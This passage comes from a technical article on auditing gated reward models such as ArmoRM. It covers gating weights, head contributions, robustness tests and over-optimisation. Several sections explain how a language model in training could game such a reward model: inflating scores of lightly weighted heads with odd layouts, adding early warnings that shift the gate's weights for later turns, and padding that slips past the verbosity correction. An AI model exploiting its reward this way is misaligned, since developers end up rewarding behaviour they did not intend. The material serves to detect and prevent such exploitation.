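The weight may also have little effect on the difference between responses' scores. Because the weights must add up to one, the gate can't lower all of them at once. If preferences on some kind of prompt are hard to predict, the gate can reduce its loss by making the score differences smaller, but only by moving weight to a head that scores most responses alike. A code head could easily score most responses alike on prompts without code. The example's output includes scores for only the five HelpSteer heads, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

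The printout also leaves out most of the weight. Code complexity and instruction following together have 28%, and the other 17 heads share the remaining 72%. The coefficients can't explain why the example response got its score, because they depend only on the prompt. The response lists "Stunning" twice, but a perfect list or a rude reply would have produced the same three numbers.

The names are still useful because they let a developer see that something odd is happening, which they couldn't see from a single score. But someone who took the names as reasons would conclude that ArmoRM judges lists of adjectives by the complexity of their code, so it is better to treat each name as a hypothesis to test.

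### Three questions about a weight

Suppose a developer sees that the gate has given helpfulness a weight of 0.4 and wants to use this to explain why one response beat another. The explanation depends on three separate questions:

- Does the helpfulness head measure helpfulness on this kind of prompt?
- Did its score decide this comparison?
- Would a different weight change the verdict in the way the name suggests?

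The answers can differ. A safety head may be accurate and have a weight of 0.6, yet play no part in choosing between two equally safe recipes. The code-complexity head could decide a comparison between recipes without measuring how complex they are. Raising the weight on an accuracy head may make the model favour clearer writing instead of more accurate writing. This could happen with ProbeRM, whose accuracy head reacted more to unclear sentences than to factual errors.

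### Why similar heads leave the weights undetermined

Even a perfectly trained gate may not have a unique set of weights. Suppose heads A and B give every response the same score r, and head C gives it the score s. The final score is

g_A r + g_B r + g_C s = (g_A + g_B) r + g_C s

Only the sum of the first two weights matters. These three gates therefore give every response the same score:

| | Head A | Head B | Head C |
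|---|---|---|---|
| Gate 1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Gate 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Gate 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The gates have the same training loss on every preference pair, so no pair could distinguish them. But if A is called "helpfulness" and B "code complexity", a reader would think that Gate 1 makes the score depend mostly on helpfulness and Gate 3 mostly on code complexity.

This can also happen when the heads aren't identical. If an overall-quality head always gives the average of the helpfulness and correctness scores, a weight of 0.2 on overall quality has the same effect as adding 0.1 to the weight on each of the other two. ArmoRM has several heads that rate the answer as a whole, so near-equivalences like this are likely. In general, changing each weight gᵢ by dᵢ leaves all rankings unchanged if the changes add up to zero and Σᵢ dᵢΔrᵢ = 0 for every pair of responses, where Δrᵢ is head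 i's score difference.

For heads that are only similar, the weights are loosely determined. Suppose the score differences of two heads have the same standard deviation, σ, and a correlation of ρ. Moving an amount δ of weight from one to the other changes the final score difference by an amount whose standard deviation is

δσ√(2(1 − ρ))

People's helpfulness and correctness ratings in HelpSteer2 have a correlation of ρ = 0.94. At that correlation, moving 0.2 of the weight from one head to the other changes the final difference by about 0.07σ, compared with 0.28σ for uncorrelated heads. The training data therefore only weakly constrain how the gate splits weight between the two heads, and the split may depend on the random starting values of the gate's parameters.

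A developer can add up the weights of similar heads and interpret the total, which should be more stable than the individual weights. Retraining the gate with different random seeds shows which weights stay the same. Wang and colleagues report no such comparison for ArmoRM, so it is unclear whether another run would also give code complexity a fifth of the weight on the synonyms prompt.

### From weights to contributions

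A head's effect on a comparison depends on its weight, gᵢ, and the difference between its scores for the two responses, Δrᵢ. Their product, gᵢΔrᵢ, is the head's contribution, and the heads' contributions add up exactly to the final score difference. In this invented example, two responses answer a cooking question, and a positive difference favours response A.

| Head | Weight | Score difference | Contribution |
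|---|---|---|---|
| Code complexity | 0.40 | +0.01 | +0.004 |
| Helpfulness | 0.25 | −0.08 | −0.020 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | +0.15 | +0.030 |
| Safety | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Total | 1.00 | | +0.014 |

Code complexity has the largest weight, but A would still win by 0.010 without its contribution. Without correctness, the total would be −0.016 and B would win. Removing a head reverses the verdict only if its contribution favours the winner and is larger than the final difference. Rescaling the remaining weights to add up to one doesn't change which response wins, because it multiplies the remaining total by a positive number.

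Converting contributions to percentages can mislead. In the example, correctness would account for 214% of the difference and helpfulness for −143%. A breakdown like Wang and colleagues' "40% for its helpfulness and 60% for its length" makes sense only when every contribution has the same sign. Percentages of a single response's score can also mislead, because adding 0.5 to all of a head's scores would change its share of every score without changing any ranking.

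ArmoRM's length correction also makes contributions ambiguous, because they can be calculated from either the original or the corrected scores. In the earlier example, a long response scored 0.70 for helpfulness and 0.80 for verbosity, a shorter one scored 0.65 and 0.40, and λ was 0.5. Suppose the helpfulness weight is 0.6. With the original scores, helpfulness contributes 0.6 × 0.05 = +0.03 in favour of the long response. With the corrected scores, it contributes 0.6 × (0.05 − 0.5 × 0.40) = −0.09, which favours the shorter one.

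Both calculations give the same final score. The original scores put the whole length penalty under verbosity, while the corrected scores divide it among the heads. The original scores are usually easier to explain, because the helpfulness figure reflects only the helpfulness head. RLHFlow's code also uses the original scores, multiplying them by the final coefficients.

### Contributions compared with gating weights

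*Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether contributions explain latent heads better than gating weights do. In their earlier work on sparse gates, the researchers had described each head by the prompts where it had the most weight. This shows where the model uses a head but not which responses the head scores highly.

The new method, CoCo (contribution contrast), ranks pairs of responses by the absolute size of the head's contribution. A language model examines the ten highest-ranked pairs and describes what they have in common. The earlier method had described one head's prompts as asking for "legal or procedural advice regarding a specific real-world situation". CoCo described a head in another model as favouring "statute citations and actionable steps" in answers to legal questions. A developer can learn much more from this second description about how a head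 scores responses.

The main comparison used one gated model with 20 latent heads, trained on Reddit answers, and three ways of choosing examples from it. The results are averages over the heads and several cut-offs, from the top 1% to the top 10% of examples.

| Examples chosen by | Head agrees with the full model | Removing the head flips the verdict | Head's accuracy | Lead over the other heads |
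|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gating weight | 77.9% | 8.3% | 64.2% | 1.2 points |
| Score difference | 85.6% | 7.5% | 64.9% | 6.6 points |
| Contribution | 93.4% | 7.9% | 78.9% | 6.2 points |

Contributions do clearly best on agreement, partly because a head's contribution is one of the terms in the final score difference. When it is large, the total is likely to have the same sign. The removal test is harder to pass, and the three methods hardly differ on it. Even among the pairs with the largest contributions, removing the head would leave the judgement unchanged about 92% of the time.

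High agreement between a head and the full model is weak evidence, on its own, that the head explains anything. In a model trained without any of the penalties for sparsity, balance and diversity, the heads agreed with the full model on 99.79% of their top examples, but removing a head flipped only 0.02% of verdicts. The heads had become nearly identical, so each agreed with the full model and none was necessary.

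Training the model differently mattered more than choosing the examples differently. CoCo also changes the training, applying the penalties to contributions instead of gating weights. When Wang, Mu and colleagues selected examples by contribution for both kinds of model, removing a head flipped 7.9% of verdicts in the model trained with penalties on contributions, but only 0.2% in the model trained with penalties on gating weights. A developer can't expect to find clear roles in a finished model if training didn't produce them.

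The results were also weaker on a large mixed collection of preferences. Removing a head from the CoCo model flipped only 1.3% of verdicts. On the examples where a head had the most weight, it was on average only 1.7 points more accurate than the other heads, compared with 17.8 points in the earlier sparse model. CoCo's accuracy as a reward model was about a point lower than the sparse model's on this collection and nearly two points lower on Reddit.

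People found the CoCo examples easier to interpret. Five annotators rated the top ten examples for five heads or features from each method on how coherent they were and how well the description fitted them, and CoCo scored highest on both. The sample was small, and coherent examples don't prove that a head behaves the same way on the rest of the data.

Some of the descriptions would be useful in an audit. One head in the model trained on the mixed collection favoured "broad, tangential exposition rather than direct answers", which a developer would want to know before using the model for training. Three other heads shared the description "Exact adherence to output-format constraints", so they may be partly redundant.

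Wang, Mu and colleagues acknowledge that CoCo can't guarantee meaningful heads, since it depends on the structure the model has learned. They add that the true structure behind people's preferences is unknown, so their measures can't show that a description is complete or unique. Both models in these comparisons use latent heads, so the agreement and removal figures may be quite different for ArmoRM's named heads. ArmoRM's released code outputs everything needed to calculate those heads' contributions.

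### Do descriptions of a head match its behaviour?

In their earlier study of sparse gates, Wang, Mu and colleagues trained 20 latent heads on the mixed preference collection. For each head, a language model described the 20 prompts with the highest weights. They tested whether a description fits the prompts where a head has the most weight, and whether the head is any better at judging those prompts, since the two are easy to confuse.

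Description fidelity measures how well a head's description fits its weights. Another language model judged whether each of 200 test prompts matched the description, and the researchers correlated its yes-or-no answers with the head's weights. They took half of the prompts from the tenth on which the head had the most weight, because otherwise too few would have activated it strongly. Specialisation is again how much more accurate the head is than the average head, but here it is measured on that top tenth.

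| Gate | Description fidelity | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.38 | 15.1 points |
| Ordinary | 0.29 | 0.1 points |
| MiCRo, first stage | 0.15 | 0.0 points |

The ordinary gate's result shows the risk of relying on descriptions. Its fidelity was not far below the sparse gate's, so a description such as "asks for computer code" could fit a head reasonably well. But its heads were no better than the others on the prompts where they had the most weight, so readers could learn something about the gate from the description but almost nothing about the head's judgement.

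A fidelity of 0.38 is also only moderate, and individual heads varied widely.

| Prompts where the head has the most weight | Description fidelity | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 0.42 | 32.0 points |
| Advice on software engineering and IT | −0.19 | 19.5 points |
| Personal advice or recommendations | 0.50 | 6.8 points |
| Illegal, harmful or sexually explicit requests | 0.62 | 3.4 points |

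The software head was clearly specialised, but its description was wrong, because the gate tended to give the head less weight on prompts that matched it. The head for harmful requests had one of the two best descriptions but was the least specialised of all 20 heads. A developer who saw a large weight on it could fairly infer that the prompt was dangerous, but not that the head was much better than the others at recognising a safe answer.

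Specialisation can also rise because the other heads get worse. The sparse model was one point less accurate overall than the ordinary one, so its heads probably gained their large leads partly because the diversity penalty made the others inaccurate on those prompts. The weights are still informative, since it matters which head the gate chooses, but the chosen head isn't necessarily 15 points better than an ordinary reward model.

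Five annotators also examined the ten prompts with the highest weights for five heads from each model. They rated the sparse model's groups of prompts as more coherent than those of the other gates, and the difference was statistically significant. Its descriptions also got the highest ratings, but that difference was not significant.

### Changing the weights on purpose

Specialisation shows that a head is good at certain prompts, but it doesn't show the effect of changing the head's weight. Wang, Mu and colleagues tested this on RPR, where which response in a pair wins can depend on the quality being judged.

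They trained ten latent heads with the requested quality written into each prompt, then removed that text for testing. For each quality, they chose the head whose 100 highest-weighted validation examples included the largest share of examples about that quality. They then set that head's weight to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 and rescaled the other weights.

Two rates compare the model's verdicts with and without the chosen head. The desired flip rate is the share of wrong verdicts that become right when the head is added, and the undesired flip rate is the share of right verdicts that become wrong. Suppose the model without the head ranks 60 of 100 pairs correctly. If adding the head corrects 25 of the 40 mistakes and reverses 6 of the 60 correct verdicts, the desired rate is 62.5%, the undesired rate is 10%, and accuracy rises to 79%.

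Both rates are needed because the chosen head makes every decision alone at a weight of 1, so a head that ranked pairs at random would correct about half the mistakes and spoil about half the correct verdicts. At that weight, the sparse model's desired rate was over 60%, which alone would be only slightly better than chance, but its undesired rate stayed low. The desired rate rose steadily with the weight and, averaged over all qualities and weights, was 4.2 points higher than the strongest alternative's.

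Choosing heads at random from the sparse model also changed many preferences. Much of the effect therefore came from differences in how the heads ranked responses, and matching heads to qualities added to the effect. The ordinary gate was much harder to steer because its heads ranked responses so similarly. This similarity matters for adapting weights to users as well as for explaining judgements.

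For a single comparison, a developer can calculate how far a weight has to move before the verdict changes. If head k has the score difference Δrₖ and the other heads have a weighted average difference of D, the final difference at weight w is wΔrₖ + (1 − w)D. If Δrₖ and D have opposite signs, the two responses tie at

w = D / (D − Δrₖ)

In the cooking example, A scores 0.15 higher on correctness and an average of 0.02 lower on the other heads, so the two responses would tie if the weight on correctness were 0.02 / 0.17 = 0.12. The actual weight is 0.20. A would still win if the gate reduced that weight by a third, but not if it halved it.

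### Attribution inside the backbone

A contribution shows how a head's score affected the verdict, but not how the backbone arrived at that score. Nadaf examined this earlier computation with reward-lens, his software library for studying the inside of reward models. The backbone has 32 layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. All 64 parts feed their outputs into the final features, so a method called attribution can calculate how much each part adds directly to the score.

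To test whether these amounts reflect what the model depends on, Nadaf used patching. He replaced one part's activity on the preferred response with its activity on the rejected response, let the rest of the network run, and measured how much the score changed. He then ranked the 64 parts by the size of these amounts and by the size of the score change, and correlated the two rankings.

| Quality | Correlation in ArmoRM | Correlation in Skywork |
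|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.28 | −0.45 |
| Correctness | 0.13 | −0.26 |
| Safety | 0.08 | −0.07 |
| Average | −0.03 | −0.26 |

Attribution didn't predict the effect of patching in either model. For helpfulness in Skywork, the last feed-forward part had the largest attribution, but patching it had almost no effect, while patching the first had a very large one. This is because every later layer builds on the first layers' output, whereas other parts can compensate for a change near the end.

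This is weak evidence about ArmoRM. Each correlation comes from a single pair of responses, because patching all 64 parts for one pair took about half an hour. Nadaf also replaced the gate with the average of the 19 heads' weight vectors. That average doesn't adapt to the prompt as the gate does, and it gives verbosity a small positive weight, although verbosity's real coefficient can be strongly negative, as for the synonyms prompt.

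The result doesn't undermine contributions from heads, because no layer comes after the weighted sum to compensate for a changed weight. Removing a head changes the score difference by exactly its contribution (before any rescaling). But the result is a reason not to apply the same logic to earlier layers. Finding a part of the backbone that adds a lot to the helpfulness score isn't enough to explain why the response scored well.

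### Smaller features and rewritten responses

Another approach is to replace the named heads with many smaller features. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, object that a helpfulness head needs expensive ratings and is itself a black box, since nothing shows what in the text raised its score. Their model, SARM, uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to re-express the internal features as a much longer list in which most entries are zero. The version based on Llama-3 8B has about 65,500 features, and only 192 can be active for any response. The score is the weighted sum of the active features.

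After training, a language model names each feature by looking at texts that activate it. A feature named for harmful actions and advice has a negative weight, and one named for ethical considerations has a positive weight. When the researchers multiplied the weight of a safety-related feature by a constant, the scores of good responses to safety prompts rose and other scores barely changed. The rise was bound to happen if those responses activated the feature, so the informative result is that few other responses activated it.

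SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 66.5 for ArmoRM, but the two models had different training data, so the comparison doesn't test the designs. SARM's features are also harder to interpret than their names suggest. When Wang, Mu and colleagues trained it on the mixed preference collection, its description fidelity was only 0.09 and its accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 83.5% for a single head. Because SARM's weights are the same for every prompt, they can't show how priorities change between prompts.

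A developer can also change the response and observe the score, without looking inside the model. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to rewrite responses so that one attribute changes, such as sentiment or length. But the language model changes other things too. In one test, a film review that began with a vowel was full of typing errors and scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the errors without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. A naive comparison would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points.

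RATE avoids this by rewriting twice. When GPT-4o changed the review back to begin with a vowel, the review still scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewritten versions gives an effect of zero, which is surely right. The reward model in this test supplied ArmoRM's backbone, and ArmoRM has the same vulnerability. When Reber and colleagues changed the sentiment of responses and then changed it back, ArmoRM's scores didn't return to their original values.

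The method works if the accidental changes are the same in both directions and affect the score independently of the attribute. That is plausible for typing errors but less certain for length, because it is hard to make an answer longer without adding content. Reber and colleagues found much smaller length effects than naive comparisons produce, and argue that reported length bias may be mostly an artefact of those comparisons. This is consistent with Singhal and colleagues' finding that training mostly produced longer answers. A model may learn to write at length because long answers tend to have other features that score well.

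Reber and colleagues treat the reward model as a black box, but rewriting is even more informative with a gated one. Both rewritten versions get the same coefficients, so for each pair of rewrites the effect on the final score is

Σᵢ (coefficient of head i) × (change in head i's score)

If making responses more helpful raises the final score mainly through the helpfulness head, the helpfulness head's name is justified on those prompts. If most of the increase comes through the code-complexity head instead, that head is measuring something closer to helpfulness.

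Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, applied rewriting to individual comparisons. They had GPT-4o make the winning response worse, or the losing one better, on each of 15 attributes, then checked whether the verdict flipped. In one example about school exams, the winning advice still won after GPT-4o made it vague but lost after GPT-4o made it encourage cheating. The three small reward models they tested had no gates. They rewrote only once, so accidental changes can affect their results, a problem RATE was designed to prevent.

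### An audit procedure

These checks are most efficient in the following order, because the early ones need only saved scores and can rule out explanations before any rewriting or retraining.

1. **Reproduce the score.** Choose two responses to the same prompt, and save the gating weights, the final coefficients and every head's score. Multiply each coefficient by the head's score difference and confirm that the results add up to the final difference. RLHFlow's example includes a similar check for one response.

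2. **Check which names apply.** Find out what data each head learned from. For a cooking question, treat ArmoRM's five code heads as unnamed until a test on rated cooking answers shows what they measure.

3. **Group similar heads.** Combine the contributions of heads whose score differences are highly correlated on similar prompts. Otherwise an arbitrary split between two heads may look like a meaningful priority.

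4. **Find what decided the comparison.** Rank the groups by contribution, and work out which of them would reverse the verdict if removed. Often none will. The accurate explanation is then that several qualities favoured the same response.

5. **Change the weight.** Calculate the weight at which the verdict would flip. Then make the same change on a few hundred held-out pairs with labels for the quality in question, and count both desired and undesired flips. A change that corrects one comparison may spoil many others.

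6. **Rewrite the responses.** Have a language model change the quality and then change it back, and compare the two rewritten versions. A person should read a sample to make sure that the quality really changed. The head with that name should react more than the others, and should account for most of the change in the final score.

7. **Retrain the gate.** Repeat steps 3 to 5 with several random seeds. For a gate like ArmoRM's this takes minutes. If the deciding group changes from one run to the next while the verdict stays the same, the explanation describes a particular training run and not a stable priority of the reward model.

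## Testing a gated reward model for robustness

Explanations and benchmark scores cover only the text a developer tested. Training pushes a language model towards whatever text scores highest, and some of that text will be unlike anything in the reward model's training data. The heads may score it wrongly, the gate may weight their scores badly, or the verbosity correction may no longer fit. The final score alone can't show which part failed, so a developer has to test each part separately.

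If a developer rewords a prompt and two responses to it, the change in the final score difference splits exactly into a part from the heads and a part from the gate. With asterisks marking the values after the rewording:

ΔR* − ΔR = Σᵢ gᵢ(Δrᵢ* − Δrᵢ) + Σᵢ (gᵢ* − gᵢ)Δrᵢ*

The first sum keeps the old weights and changes the scores, and the second changes the weights. Suppose the weights on helpfulness and safety are 0.7 and 0.3, and response A leads by 0.10 on helpfulness and trails by 0.10 on safety. A wins by 0.04. After the rewording, the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, A's lead on helpfulness is 0.08, its safety gap is unchanged, and A loses by 0.028. The gate caused most of the change, accounting for −0.054 against −0.014 for the heads. If the developer rewords only the responses, the gate's part is zero.

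### Heads that react to the wrong things

Rewording tests are a good way to find weak heads. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered RewardBench's examples in 28 ways that shouldn't change which response is better. They paraphrased text, added typos, put spaces around punctuation and renamed variables in code. Ten of the highest-scoring reward models on RewardBench lost accuracy, in many cases falling below the 50% expected from guessing.

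Wu and colleagues also trained their own reward models, one in the standard way and one with an extra penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. Each cell gives the accuracy before and after the alterations.

| RewardBench category | Standard training | With the paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
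| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty made the model more stable, even under alterations other than paraphrasing, but lowered its accuracy on the original text. On Safety, the standard model was still more accurate after the alterations.

In every RewardBench maths problem, the correct solution puts its final answer in a box and the incorrect one under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to 73% in one case. ArmoRM's 97.3 on Reasoning may also depend partly on formatting. Swapping the formats for ArmoRM would test this, and any loss would come from the heads rather than the gate, because the prompts don't change.

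The Ties category in *RewardBench 2* can help measure noise in the heads. It contains questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, by a margin larger than the spread among the correct answers. All the answers to a question get the same gating weights, so a developer can see which heads score "red" and "green" differently even though both are equally good.

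Nadaf tested ArmoRM and Skywork for specific biases by comparing pairs of responses that differed in one trait. The table gives effect sizes in standard deviations, where a positive value means the model scored the biased version higher.

| Trait | ArmoRM | Skywork | Pairs tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.02 | −1.13 | 3 |
| Confident tone | +2.40 | −2.08 | 2 |
| Formatting | +0.91 | −0.95 | 2 |
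| Flattery or agreement | −11.92 | −5.82 | 2 |

These samples are far too small to show that ArmoRM rewards confidence or ignores length. With two pairs, an effect size can be very large just because the two differences happen to be similar. Nadaf describes the probes as diagnostic and recommends using 10 to 30 times as many examples.

### What it costs to concentrate the weights

Even if every head is equally reliable, the gate affects how much noise reaches the final score. Suppose each head's error has variance σ², and any two heads' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the final score's error is

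σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)Σᵢ gᵢ²]

The sum of squared weights is 1/K when K heads have equal weights and 1 when a single head has all the weight. For 19 heads and ρ = 0.5, the error variance is 0.53σ² with equal weights and σ² with one head. The standard deviation is therefore 38% larger with one head.

Relying on a single head instead of weighting the heads equally can double the number of ranking mistakes. Suppose the better response's true score is 0.05 higher on every head, and each head measures that difference with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.05. Equal weights rank about 8% of such pairs wrongly, compared with about 16% for a single head.

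Concentrating weight on one head still helps if that head is much more relevant than the others. With these correlations, one head beats an equal average if its true score difference is more than 1.38 times the average across all 19 heads. On a request for a poem, the code heads probably add little except noise, so moving weight away from them should help.

Using a single head instead of an equal average increases error variance most when the heads' errors are independent. At ρ = 0, a single head has 19 times the error variance of the equal average, but at ρ = 0.9 it has only about 1.1 times as much. Wang, Mu and colleagues trained their sparse gate with a penalty that made the heads' score differences almost uncorrelated. If the heads' errors are also nearly independent, the gate loses most of the benefit of averaging, which may partly explain its lower accuracy.

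ArmoRM's gate is much less concentrated, at least on the synonyms prompt. If the 17 heads other than code complexity and instruction following shared the remaining weight equally, the error variance at ρ = 0.5 would be 0.54σ², hardly more than if all 19 heads had equal weight.

A developer can estimate σ and ρ by having the heads score several paraphrases of the same response. Since the paraphrases have the same meaning, most of the variation in each head's scores is error. The spread of a head's scores estimates σ, and the correlation between different heads' scores across the paraphrases estimates ρ. If ρ is high, the heads share errors that no choice of weights can average away. This is likely in a model like ArmoRM, where all the heads use the output of the same backbone.

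### Poor weights on unfamiliar prompts

A softmax gate always outputs weights that add up to one, even for a prompt unlike any in its training data. A developer can check how well the gate generalises by leaving whole kinds of prompt out of that data. If the gate's average weights rank responses to the omitted kinds of prompt more accurately than the weights it outputs for them, the gate is making the reward model worse on those prompts. The heads' scores are identical in both cases, so the difference in accuracy comes from the gate.

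Small changes to a prompt should also leave the weights nearly unchanged. Wu and colleagues provide a demanding test, which inserts the better response into the prompt with an instruction to ignore it. The user's request is the same, so a robust gate should output almost the same weights.

Another test is to compare each head's accuracy with its average weight on a given kind of prompt, though small accuracy gaps can mislead. In one of Wang, Mu and colleagues' runs, the most accurate head on professional questions scored 68.8% but got 25% of the weight, while another scored 67.5% and got 55%. That difference in accuracy is only five of the 384 questions, so it is weak evidence of misrouting. The 3.7-point gap they found on academic questions, about 23 of 617, is more convincing.

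### What a model in training can exploit

A language model trained on single-turn prompts can't change the gate's weights, because they depend only on the prompt and the model controls only the response. With the weights fixed for each prompt, the model can increase its reward only by raising the heads' scores, either by writing better answers or by exploiting the heads' mistakes.

A model can exploit a reward head even when the head's weight is small. Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.50 and code readability 0.05 on a history question. If the model can raise its correctness score by only 0.02, it gains 0.010 in reward, whereas an odd layout that raises its code-readability score by 0.60 gains it 0.030. This can happen because the softmax gives every head some weight, and a linear head's score has no built-in upper limit, even though the head was trained on ratings between 0 and 1. A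 developer should log every head's contribution during training and read the responses whenever a head's scores leave the range of its ratings.

In a conversation, the model's own replies can affect the gate. Wang and colleagues include earlier turns in the prompt, so the model's first reply is part of the gate's input when the reward model scores its second. In an invented example, a user asks for help with a complaint letter and then for a shorter version. After a plain first reply, the gate weights helpfulness at 0.8 and safety at 0.2. After a first reply full of legal warnings, it weights each at 0.5. A second reply that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety gets 0.66 in the first conversation and 0.75 in the second. The model could therefore learn to add warnings early because they raise the scores of later replies.

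This can happen only if the model writes the earlier replies during training and the reward for later turns also reinforces those replies. If the earlier turns come from a fixed dataset, the model can't control the weights.

To measure the risk that a model's earlier replies shift the gate's weights, a developer can vary those replies, keep the user's messages and the final reply the same, and record how far the weights move. The first turn serves as a control during training because its weights can't change on a fixed set of opening prompts. If the average weights on later turns drift during training, the model's own replies are probably moving them, although users' follow-up messages may also have changed.

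### Why the verbosity correction can stop working

The constants in ArmoRM's correction remove each head's correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback as a whole, but a head's scores can still correlate strongly with verbosity on particular kinds of prompt.

Suppose half the prompts ask for facts and half ask for essays, and verbosity has the same average and spread in both. When the verbosity score rises by 1, the helpfulness score rises by 0.1 on average for facts and by 0.7 for essays. Across all prompts the average slope is 0.4, so subtracting 0.4 times the verbosity score removes the overall correlation. (This uses ordinary correlation for simplicity, whereas ArmoRM uses rank correlation.)

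| Kind of prompt | Slope before correction | Slope after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Essays | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| All prompts | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The corrected head now penalises longer factual answers too much and still rewards longer essays. Rewarding longer essays may be right if the extra length improves them, but we can't tell from the overall correlation whether it does.

Training can also break a correction that initially works. Suppose that padding usually raises the verbosity score by 0.10 and the helpfulness score by 0.05. With a constant of 0.5, the correction cancels the helpfulness gain exactly. If the model then starts producing a kind of padding that raises verbosity by only 0.05 and helpfulness by 0.10, the corrected score rises by 0.075, so training favours that padding. The final coefficient on verbosity is often negative, so a model may also learn to cut useful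 detail if the other heads don't penalise the loss.

For each kind of prompt, a developer should measure how the final score correlates with the number of tokens among responses to the same prompt. The developer should repeat this during training with new responses from the current model. Recalculating the constants on those responses shows how far the original correction has drifted.

The correction also adds noise. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained heads on HelpSteer2 and tested them on pairs of responses written in the same style. The verbosity scores should therefore have differed little within a pair. The differences averaged zero, but their variance was 0.55, compared with 0.83 for helpfulness. If ArmoRM's verbosity head is similarly noisy, subtracting its score adds the same error to every other head, which raises ρ.

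### Detailed answers and RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether a reward model can recognise a better answer when style points the other way. It evaluated nearly 40 reward models and found that even leading ones struggled to beat chance under these conditions. In the Easy tasks, the better response is detailed and the worse one concise. In the Normal tasks both have the same style, and in the Hard tasks the better response is the concise one. Zhang, Liu and colleagues report scores for nine models, including these four:

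| Reward model | Parameters | How it combines objectives | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 8 billion | gate | 82.5 | 70.8 | 50.1 | 67.8 |
| URM | 8 billion | gate | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 | 70.0 |
| Skywork-Reward | 8 billion | single score | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-4 | 340 billion | fixed weights | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |

A model that ignored style would score about the same on all three kinds of task. ArmoRM scores 32 points higher on Easy than on Hard, where it does no better than guessing. This gap shows that it still favours detailed answers despite the correction. Skywork-Reward favours them even more, with a gap of 42 points.

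Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue that multi-objective models do relatively poorly on Easy tasks because their style penalties count against detailed answers that are also better. ArmoRM's result fits this explanation, but the table compares whole models with different data and backbones, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the gate or the correction. A developer could test the correction by setting all its constants to zero and rerunning the benchmark with the same gating weights. They could test the gate by keeping the correction and applying the gate's average weights to every prompt.

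A weaker correlation with response length doesn't guarantee better rankings. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) builds an ungated reward model from sparse, non-negative latent factors. On the Hard tasks, its scores had a correlation of 0.123 with length, compared with 0.488 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. But the reported averages imply that it ranked only about 36% of the Hard pairs correctly, against 34% for the ordinary model. Both are far below chance, so length was not the only cause of the model's errors.

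### Newer tests of the whole model

Strong reward models score about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* than on the original RewardBench. The new benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. In most categories the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%.

ArmoRM scored 66.5 in the comparison with SARM, about 24 points below its average on the original benchmark. The top model in the results reported in *RewardBench 2*, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored 84.1 with a backbone the same size as ArmoRM's. URM, which also has a gate, scored 73.9, and the original 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward, which outputs a single score, reached 73.1. The large gap between the two gated models suggests that data and backbones matter more than whether a model has a gate.

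ArmoRM also did badly on PersonalLLM, where Wang, Mu and colleagues simulated five users by giving each one a different weighting of ten other reward models. Each test pair contained the responses that a simulated user ranked highest and lowest, so the pairs should have been easy. ArmoRM ranked 69.2% correctly without adjustment to the users, compared with 92.4% for a single head on a 3-billion-parameter backbone. The test measures agreement with other reward models, though, not with people.

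None of these results isolates the gate's effect or shows how well a model would train on the scores. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), reward models had improved so much that, among the top ones, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after training. *RewardBench 2* found that the right reward model depends on the model being trained. If the two come from different model families, results can be considerably worse, whatever the reward model's benchmark score.

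### Measuring over-optimisation

The usual test for over-optimisation uses a second, more reliable reward model, often called the gold model. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses to each prompt, and the gold model scores the response that the reward model rated highest. As n grows, the reward model's score for the chosen response keeps rising. If the gold score starts to fall, the selection is favouring responses that the reward model overrates.

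Researchers express the amount of selection as a distance from the original model:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing from 4 responses gives a distance of 0.64, and choosing from 405 gives about 5.

The problem is worse when the gate concentrates its weights on a few heads. Among 16 equally good responses with independent, normally distributed errors, the highest-scoring one has an expected error 1.77 standard deviations above average. With 19 heads whose errors each have standard deviation σ and pairwise correlation ρ = 0.5, that expected error is 1.28σ for equal weights and 1.77σ when one head has all the weight.

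Best-of-n can also test the gate with little extra compute. The developer generates the responses once, saves all the heads' scores, and then selects twice, once with the gate's weights and once with the best fixed weights. The heads and responses are identical, so any difference between the two gold scores comes from the weights. It helps to group the prompts by which head has the most weight and plot each group separately, because a single exploitable head may affect only a few kinds of prompt.

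### Training the heads and a preference score together

Zhang, Liu and colleagues studied whether named heads make a reward model harder to exploit. Their model, SMORM, has one head for overall preference and others for ratings such as helpfulness and verbosity. The training loss is the sum of the Bradley-Terry loss on preference pairs and the squared error on ratings, and both terms update the shared backbone.

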